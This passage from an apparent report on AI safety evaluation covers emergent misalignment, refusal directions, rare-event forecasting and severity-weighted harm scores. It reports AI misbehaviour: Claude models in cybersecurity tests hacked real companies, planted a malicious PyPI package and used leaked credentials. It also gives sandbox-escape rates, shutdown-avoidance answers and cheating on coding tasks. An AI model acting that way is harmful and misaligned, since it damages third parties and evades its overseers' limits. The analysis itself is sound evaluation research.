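The weapons result is the most relevant to a combined harm score and the least certain. Most of the weapons questions count as science, so a training set with even one science example removes nearly all of them. Of the 400 questions, one remained for the models trained on evil answers, one for those trained on invented facts, two for those trained on sycophancy and 49 for those trained on wrong science. Domingues and colleagues dropped all four cases, so EMERGE can't show whether training a model to be evil makes it more willing to help with weapons. Some training sets also left fewer than 100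 questions for hallucination or sycophancy. The check that models had learned the behaviours they were trained on used only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy.

The AI judges were also least reliable on the two behaviours that seem less connected to the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a human and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, both judges scored 0.30 on weapons, and they scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. These figures come from only about 22 answers per behaviour, but judging errors may partly explain why the two behaviours seem less connected.

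### What the common component measures

Domingues and colleagues also looked for a common component in the shifts, as a factor analysis would. One component explained 77.5% of the variance, compared with the 12.5% it would explain if the eight behaviours were unrelated. A second component, mostly deception, explained 9.8%, and a third, mostly weapons, explained 4.1%.

The 77.5% figure could mean that one tendency drives most of the behaviours, or that the common component measures how easily fine-tuning changes a model. A model that changes easily will show larger shifts in almost every behaviour. The researchers subtracted each training set's average before the analysis, so most of the remaining differences are between the eight models. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, and the models ranked in a similar order for most training sets. Ministral also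 lost the most general capability. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched.

Models with the same overall score often misbehaved in different ways. Domingues and colleagues also put Betley's eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models and compared the 1,317 pairs that gave misaligned answers at the same rate. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code, the original method, produced no misaligned answers to Betley's questions on average but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

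EMERGE evaluates what models write, and their actions as agents may not follow the same pattern. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several models fine-tuned on records of agents using tools. The models got worse by similar amounts on general tests of hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents.

### Shared directions inside the model

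A language model processing text holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to these numbers. Researchers can add this pattern while the model runs, which they call steering, or remove it, and see how the model's behaviour changes. If one direction controls many kinds of misbehaviour, they share a cause in that model.

OpenAI researchers found a direction like this, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the "toxic persona" because the training texts that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Of the features tested, it was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models.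 Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal.

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker. He found a small set of directions for each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports. Any two sets overlapped by about 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% expected for random sets.

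He then removed the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment. The evidence that misalignment requires them is weaker, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. It may have stayed safe because it learned little from the bad examples.

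A shared direction would also help explain why training on harmful examples in one domain affects behaviour in others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research arguing that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable way for a model to fit the bad examples than learning to misbehave in only one domain. However, Rao and colleagues found that internal changes that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

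The spread is also uneven inside models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training questions and those on test questions, but the degree of misalignment in the answers varied by question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty raised that score to at least 74.6%, but more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned, which suggests that dishonesty and the other misbehaviour don't have exactly the same cause.

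### One refusal direction or several?

*Minionese* (2026) recounts that early research on refusal, by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, found a single direction that controlled it. Removing this direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later identified groups of up to five independent directions, where every combination of the directions in a group controls refusal. *Minionese* also describes research that separated recognising a request as harmful from refusing it, so a model can comply even when its activations still represent the request as harmful.

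*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and some pairs were close to unrelated. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds of refusal share a core, and each kind has additional features that mostly affect how the model refuses.

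This may be why damage to refusal spreads so easily. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that training a coding model on 300 harmful examples about general subjects weakened its refusal of harmful coding requests more than training it on either of two sets of harmful coding examples. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that removing a model's refusals in one domain could also make it refuse less in unrelated domains, and that the size of this effect depended on the first domain.

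### Does safety training spread too?

If domains share a cause, good training in one should improve the others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual training with conversations about health that rewarded beneficial behaviour. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on one test. On impossible coding tasks, the share of cases without cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

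This is strong evidence of transfer across subjects, but less clear evidence of transfer across kinds of behaviour. The health conversations were part of a project that rewarded broad traits, such as truthfulness and caution about risk, which would be useful in many of the other tests. Training a model only to refuse questions about dangerous drugs might not reduce its cheating at all.

Transfer also works between software tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up a defence for AI agents using 55 tasks with computer files, then tested it on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. Attacks succeeded at most 13.3% of the time with any of these tools, though they were the same general kind of attack the defence was set up against.

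Safety training carried over less well in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026). A model trained to respect limits on its permissions in one kind of task broke them in none of 48 attempts at such tasks. In a different kind of task, allocating resources, it made profitable violations in 27.4% of 62 attempts, compared with 45.2% for a model without the safety training. The training helped in the new domain, but a tester who tested only the first kind of task would have badly underestimated the remaining risk. *ClawSafety* (2026) hypothesizes a similar gap between chatbots and agents.

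### From one damaged model to many released ones

These experiments show that harmful tendencies can share a cause within a model, but not that released models differ mainly in that cause. Similarly, alcohol worsens a person's balance, speech and memory together, but sober people with the best balance don't necessarily have the best memory, because their differences have other causes.

A simple model makes the same point with numbers. Suppose a model's harm rate in each domain is g + s, where g is a tendency shared by all its domains and s is specific to one domain and unrelated to the others. Across many models, the correlation between two domains is then

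Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(s))

where Var is the variance. If released models have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in g and 3 points in s, the correlation is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Fine-tuning that raises g by 20 points would still raise the rate in every domain by 20 points. So strong spread within a model is compatible with weak correlations between models.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report both kinds of evidence. Health training improved scores on most of their other tests, but across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment tests was only 0.107. The best single component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data, which suggests a real but small common factor. These tests vary widely in design and subject, whereas PropensityBench, which found correlations above 0.9, used the same test design in every domain.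 The study also covers only one developer's models, which may differ less than models from different companies do.

How safe a model is before fine-tuning can also be a poor predictor of how safe it is afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), some models started out much less misaligned than others because of the texts used in their early training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all the models became misaligned, and the initially safer ones showed no meaningful extra resistance. After a model is fine-tuned, evaluators should therefore retest it in every domain they measured before, even if the new examples concern only one.

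The case for a common factor is also weakest for models with low or moderate overall rates of misalignment, which probably include most released models. In EMERGE, profiles differed most among these models. Models with high rates had similar profiles, perhaps because most of their behaviours were already close to the maximum. A released model with good safety training is much more like the models with low or moderate rates, so a low overall rate is a poor guide to which harmful behaviours remain.

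## How can an average hide a narrow but catastrophic tendency?

In a new hypothetical example, an evaluator tests two models, A and B, in ten hazard domains, with 300 trials in each. In nine domains, the harm is usually reversible, as with small frauds. The tenth is biosecurity, where one harmful act could kill thousands of people.

| Harmful propensity (%) | Each of the nine domains | Biosecurity | Average of all ten |
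|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

B helps someone make a pathogen once in every 1,000 opportunities and A never does, yet B is about five times safer by the average. The average hides this difference in three ways, which need different remedies.

### Compensation and dilution

The first is compensation, in which B's good results in nine domains offset its bad result in the tenth, biosecurity. B's rate of harmful actions in biosecurity trials could rise to 36% before its average reached A's 4.5%, since (9 × 1 + 36)/10 = 4.5. Compensation would occur even if the evaluator knew every rate exactly.

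The second is dilution. Biosecurity carries a tenth of the weight in a set of ten domains, but only a twentieth if the evaluator adds ten more domains of minor harm. A version of B that acted harmfully in 36% of biosecurity trials and 1% of trials in every other domain would tie with A at 4.5% on the ten domains. On the twenty, it would average 2.75% and A would average 4.75%, although neither model had changed.

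The choice of categories determines how much each hazard counts in the average, even if no weights are stated. PropensityBench counts biosecurity and chemical security as two of its four domains, which gives them half the total. EMERGE puts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into one of eight behaviours, which makes up an eighth of the average. Neither choice is wrong, but a designer who splits one of ten equal categories into three raises its share from 10% to 25%, perhaps without meaning to.

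Printing the score for each domain beside the average would expose the first two problems. It would not help with the third, rarity, because those scores may be wrong.

### What a clean test rules out

B has a 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, chance of completing 300 biosecurity trials without a harmful act, so in roughly three tests out of four the evaluator would record zero harmful acts for both models. In another 22% of tests, B would fail exactly once, giving a measured rate of 0.33%, more than three times the true one.

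If B's other results come out as expected, a single biosecurity failure raises its average only from 0.90% to 0.93%. Chance variation in the other nine domains typically moves the average by about 0.17 percentage points, so nobody could spot the one failure that matters from the average.

A simple formula gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open. If a model acts harmfully with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

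(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A's 300 clean trials are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, ten times B's actual rate. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower that bound to 0.01%. Even a model that met that standard could act harmfully 100 times in a million opportunities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) makes the same point about released models, that they are now used so heavily that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur.

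The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty scenarios run ten times each provide less information than 300 different scenarios, and testing a model with polite requests, however many, doesn't put a bound on what it does under pressure.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. It also calculated that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use, depending on how often the tested situations come up.

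### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Running 30,000 trials per domain is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare behaviour from fewer. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by running the prompt many times. For one specific harmful sentence, the evaluator can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

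Most of the danger comes from the worst prompts, and the worst of 1,000 prompts is usually worse than the worst of 100. The method assumes that this growth is regular. It turns each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the top scores often follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in n scores above ψ, then

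ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it to larger n. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The next table works through an invented case in which the evaluator has tested 1,000 prompts and the factor is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | |
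|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably reveal nothing, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that works about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Some forecasts missed badly, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points. Underestimates are the dangerous errors,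 because they can lead a developer to overlook a real risk. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A second experiment tested something closer to harmful propensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different standing instructions. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

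Whether this method would catch Model B depends on how its 0.1% is spread across situations. If B has a 10% chance of acting harmfully in one situation out of 100, about three of the evaluator's 300 situations would be dangerous, and running each situation 50 times would almost certainly expose them. If B instead always acts harmfully in one situation out of 1,000 and never in any other, the test has a 74% chance of missing that situation. Repeating the other situations would not help, because their elicitation probabilities are zero and there is no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues also assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and they checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, far short of the billions of requests that popular models receive.

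Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost of the repeated runs. They steer the model's activations to produce a less safe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated rate = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version), counting safe answers as zero

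If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size from 500 samples and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

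Their results also show that models can rank differently on rare failures than on common ones. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. With few tries per request, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 tries it had answered more of the requests harmfully than Qwen had.

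These counts depend on an AI judge that decides which answers are harmful. If each request were tried 10,000 times, a judge that mistook one safe answer in 10,000 for a harmful one would wrongly flag about 63% of the requests. This judge probably does better, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. But measuring rarer behaviour requires a more accurate judge.

Another approach is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that, for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, replaying realistic conversations before release predicted misbehaviour in use substantially better than existing evaluations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this technique also loses precision once events are rare enough. Collecting typical examples of a rare behaviour for researchers to study is no easier.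 *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for doing so on behaviours as simple as using a swear word, and none was both efficient and faithful to how the model misbehaves.

### Why a general factor doesn't remove the problem

If harmful tendencies in different domains were strongly correlated, a low average would be evidence of a low rate in biosecurity too, but it would be too imprecise to separate A from B. Suppose models' biosecurity rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points and correlate at 0.95 with their average in the other nine domains. A prediction based on that average would still typically miss by about three points, which is 30 times B's biosecurity rate. The average could distinguish a model that often helps with pathogens from one that seldom does, but not a model that never helps from one that helps once in 1,000 times.

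The factor also doesn't protect a buyer from exceptions. B is an exception because it is safer in nine domains but more dangerous in the tenth, and a buyer who chooses the lowest average would pick it. Real exceptions can be less extreme. For example, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar totals but very different rates of self-proliferation.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared each model's average harm score with its average on the worst 5% of prompts. They conclude that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst results, but their results table contains no such pair. Both measures rank the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are next to each other, swap places. Those two differ by only 8% on the worst prompts.

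This does not vindicate the average, because the worst 5% is about 45 prompts, so these failures show up dozens of times in one test. They also count toward the average, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they supply about half of it, whereas biosecurity supplies about 1% of Model B's average.

### The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had first disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

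Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a security company's live database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

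How rare this tendency looks depends on which runs are counted. The four incidents took place in seven runs, and Anthropic found nothing else as severe when it later searched about 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of one run in 69 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model presumably never had both an impossible task and a way onto the internet, so the rate is weak evidence about propensity. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The harmful response was common in a rare situation, much like the version of Model B that always fails in one situation out of 1,000, which is the hardest kind to forecast.

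The table gives results for eight models in this simulation and a second one. In the second, the model could finish a coding task only by getting past the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Share of runs (%) | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
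| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every simulation, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. In a third simulation, based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, none of the eight models attacked. The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.22. Eight related models are too few to prove much, but they rank quite differently even on these two closely related tests of recklessness.

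The overall results published earlier ranked the models differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, rated the model roughly level with Opus 4.8 on alignment, slightly behind an earlier model called Mythos Preview, and ahead of all other previous Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. But in the hacking simulation, those two did severe harm about a quarter as often as Mythos 5. The order also reverses for two newer models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic described Opus 5 as its most aligned model on the same kind of audit, but Opus 5 did severe harm in the hacking simulation more than twice as often as Sonnet 5.

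Only the rankings can be compared, because the sizes of the gaps have no common unit. The audit behind the overall results scores the severity of misbehaviour from 1 to 10 and averages the scores across about 2,900 investigations, while the simulation counts runs with at least one severely harmful act. The simulation was also unfair to Mythos 5 in one respect, because Anthropic designed it around situations in which Mythos 5 and a few other models had already failed. In addition, an automated investigator was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were correct when they concluded that nothing was real. Anthropic advises caution about both the absolute rates and the finer details of the ranking.

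The failure was missing from the audit's results, not averaged away. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it says that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". No scoring rule, even one that weights by severity, can include the result of a test that was never run. The separate results did contain a milder warning. In a test built from real coding sessions, Anthropic had found Mythos 5 more prone than Opus 4.8 to take destructive actions and bypass safety guardrails.

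Overall results affected one important decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first included exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

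Anthropic has since added simulations of these incidents to its standard pre-release tests. How their scores are combined with the others will matter, because the audit uses about 1,450 scenarios. If one of the simulations were added as just another scenario, getting the worst possible score on it every time, rather than the best, would raise a model's average by only about 0.006 points on the scale from 1 to 10.

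## Can weighting by severity repair the score?

The plain average ranks Model B as safer than Model A because it gives helping to make a pathogen the same weight as committing a small fraud. Severity weights can correct this by making the worse act count for more. But the weights can't come from tests of a model's behaviour, and a large weight magnifies any error in the rate it multiplies.

### Expected harm

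The standard way to combine how often something goes wrong with how bad it is when it does is to calculate expected harm:

expected harm = sum over all domains of (exposure × rate × severity)

Exposure is the number of situations in which the model could do harm in that domain. The rate is its harmful propensity, and severity is the average damage from one harmful act. If the model has 100,000 opportunities a year to commit a small fraud, takes 1% of them and costs a customer $50 each time, its expected harm from fraud is $50,000 a year.

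Most safety tests measure only how often a model behaves harmfully. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 give a principled reason for those levels. They propose using probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power to estimate how likely each failure is and how bad its consequences would be.

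Adding exposure alone can change the results considerably. Yu and colleagues took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused four kinds of harmful request and combined them with how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Kind of request | Not refused | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
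| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |

The failure rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of nine, but the expected numbers of harmful answers differ by a factor of about 1,000. An answer that encourages self-harm would therefore have to be about 1,000 times as bad as one with sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to expected harm.

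Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample. Exposure is even harder to estimate in biosecurity, because people who want to make a pathogen would look for the model most willing to help them. It is also hard to estimate for agents, since there are few records of how often an agent's task is blocked while it has access to a forbidden tool.

Severity is also hard to estimate, even when the harm is financial. In HarmBench, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of copyright tests that used known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Yu and colleagues multiply this rate by 3.65 million queries a year, the share of real conversations that contain such prompts (about 1%), the share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%) and damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

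But $31,591 is the midpoint of past court awards on a logarithmic scale, and calculating expected harm requires their average. Most awards in the data fall between a few hundred dollars and a few million, so the largest ones pull the average far above the midpoint. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the published spread, the average is about $400,000, and the expected cost is about 13 times as high as the midpoint implies. Using the midpoint could understate the expected harm from a pathogen by much more, because most attempts to make one would fail and a few might kill thousands.

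Expected harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers in distress. For suicide attempts that caused injury, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from exposure, because they estimate ChatGPT's platform share at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Per conversation, their figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 has about 1.5 times the potential harm of GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator might care about the total, but a clinic choosing between the two models should assume the same exposure for both.

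Some critics reject probabilistic risk assessment for AI because the method suits components that break at random, whereas AI failures often arise from interactions between people, software and institutions. Yu and colleagues reply that failures in nuclear power and aviation often arise the same way, and that engineers there still use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. This is a fair defence of rough estimates, but they may be too imprecise for choosing between two models.

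### The weight that decides the ranking

Suppose exposure is the same in all ten domains of the two-model example. A harmful act has a severity of 1 in each of the nine ordinary domains and w in biosecurity. With one opportunity in each domain, the expected harm is

Model A: 9 × 0.05 + 0 × w = 0.45

Model B: 9 × 0.01 + 0.001 × w = 0.09 + 0.001w

The models tie when w is 360. B is less harmful if w is lower, and A is less harmful if w is higher. The test results don't show whether the right weight is above or below 360.

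Which model is safer can depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose an ordinary harmful act costs $1,000, a successful biological attack kills 5,000 people, and a government values preventing one death at $10 million. If one in 10,000 harmful acts in biosecurity leads to such an attack, the average act there costs $5 million. It should then weigh 5,000 times as much as an ordinary act, and A is safer. If only one in a million does, the average act costs $50,000, the weight is 50, and B is safer.

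The severity ratio at which the models tie also depends on exposure. If each ordinary domain offers 1,000 times as many opportunities for harm as biosecurity, a harmful act in biosecurity has to be 360,000 times as bad as an ordinary one before A comes out ahead.

The OECD handbook describes several ways to obtain weights from people. In budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the indicators. This can't produce a weight of 360, because an expert who gives each of the nine ordinary domains one point has only 91 left for biosecurity. In another method, people compare two indicators at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, which is also too narrow. Conjoint analysis infers the weights from people's choices between complete profiles, so it could produce much larger weights.

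The handbook points out that the weights in a weighted sum are trade-offs, although people often read them as measures of importance. It would therefore be better to ask experts how many small frauds would be as bad as one act of help with a pathogen than to ask them how important biosecurity is.

Who answers also matters. The handbook argues that the weights between broad areas, such as the economy and the environment, are political and that ordinary voters should set them. Voters can't be expected to know how often help from a model would lead to an attack, so it would make sense to ask specialists about the likely consequences and the public about how bad those consequences are.

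### A large weight on an uncertain rate

Suppose everyone agrees to give biosecurity a weight of 1,000. Model A's ordinary harm is 0.45, and with 300 trials per domain, chance typically moves this by only about 0.04. The model showed no harmful behavior in its biosecurity trials, but that result is consistent with any rate from 0 to 1%, so biosecurity could add anywhere from 0 to 10 to the score. The weighted score therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about the biosecurity rate.

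Model B's true expected harm is 1.09, but B usually completes its 300 biosecurity trials without a failure. If the other domains come out as expected, B then scores 0.09 and looks five times safer than A. With one failure, it scores 3.42. So even with a weight that correctly favours A, the measured score usually favours B.

A cautious evaluator could use the highest rate consistent with each test's results. After two clean tests, A would score 10.45 and B 10.09, so B would still have the better score. This rule does give developers a reason to run more trials, since a longer clean test lowers the score. About 6,700 clean trials would reduce the most that biosecurity could add to 0.45, the size of A's ordinary harm.

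Severity weights can also help evaluators decide how to divide a limited number of trials among domains. The evaluator in the example runs 3,000 trials, 300 in each domain. Running 100 in each ordinary domain and 2,100 in biosecurity instead would raise the typical chance error in A's ordinary harm from 0.04 to about 0.07, but would reduce the most biosecurity harm that a clean test could fail to rule out from 10 to about 1.4.

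### Why severity grades can't be multiplied

Estimating damage is difficult, so many benchmarks grade it. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of whether models help with dangerous science, grades each request from 1 to 5 for the severity of the hazard. It then grades the answer from 1 to 4 for how easily someone could carry it out (E) and from 1 to 4 for how much new risk it adds (N). Unless the model refuses, the score is

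severity × (E + N) / 8

The least useful answer to a level 4 request scores 1 (4 × 2/8), and so does the most useful answer to a level 1 request (1 × 8/8). The grades give no reason to think these two answers are equally harmful.

Severity grades are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the size of the steps. Suppose 50 of one model's answers have severity grade 2 and ten of another's have grade 5. If the grades count as the numbers 1 to 5, the first model has the higher total, 100 against 50. If each grade is instead ten times as bad as the one below, starting from 1, the second model has the higher total, 100,000 against 500. Both scales keep the grades in order, but they rank the two models differently.

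Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that adding severity ratings makes sense only if every step on the scale is the same size. Multiplying them also requires a true zero, so that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

Grades also tend to understate the gap between minor and catastrophic harm. In *SciHazard*, the top severity grade counts only five times as much as the bottom one. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) converts low, medium and high severity into 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so three minor disclosures count as much as one serious one. Model B would win easily on either scale, since neither allows a weight near 360.

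The car industry used a score like this for years. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part could fail and grade each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They used to multiply the three grades to get a risk priority number. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure graded 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one graded 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second causes only a minor annoyance.

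*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) had already criticised these duplicate values and the score's uneven sensitivity to small changes. Raising severity from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product when the other two grades are both 1, but 100 when they are both 10.

AIAG (2008), an American car industry group, suggested in its manual that engineers stop using the product of the three grades as their main measure of risk. In a joint handbook with its German counterpart, AIAG (2019) replaced the product with tables that assign an "action priority" to each combination of grades. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard, introduced the same method.

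Wheeler suggests the simpler method of sorting failures by severity first and using the other grades only to break ties. An AI evaluator could compare models on biosecurity first, and on the other domains only if they tie. This would rank A ahead of B if the evaluator knew the true rates. But after two clean tests, the models tie on biosecurity, and B ranks ahead because it does better on the other nine domains.

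Replacing multiplication with a table still leaves problems. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) studied tables that set a priority from one grade for frequency and one for severity. He found that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, under 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. These tables can be worse than random guessing when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe.

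For example, suppose a table grades frequency and severity as low up to 50 and high above 50, and gives medium priority to a hazard with one high grade. A hazard with a frequency of 40 and a severity of 40 has an expected harm of 40 × 40 = 1,600 but gets low priority. One with a frequency of 90 and a severity of 5 has an expected harm of 90 × 5 = 450 but gets medium priority. AI hazards may often follow this pattern, with fraud common but mild and help with pathogens rare but severe.

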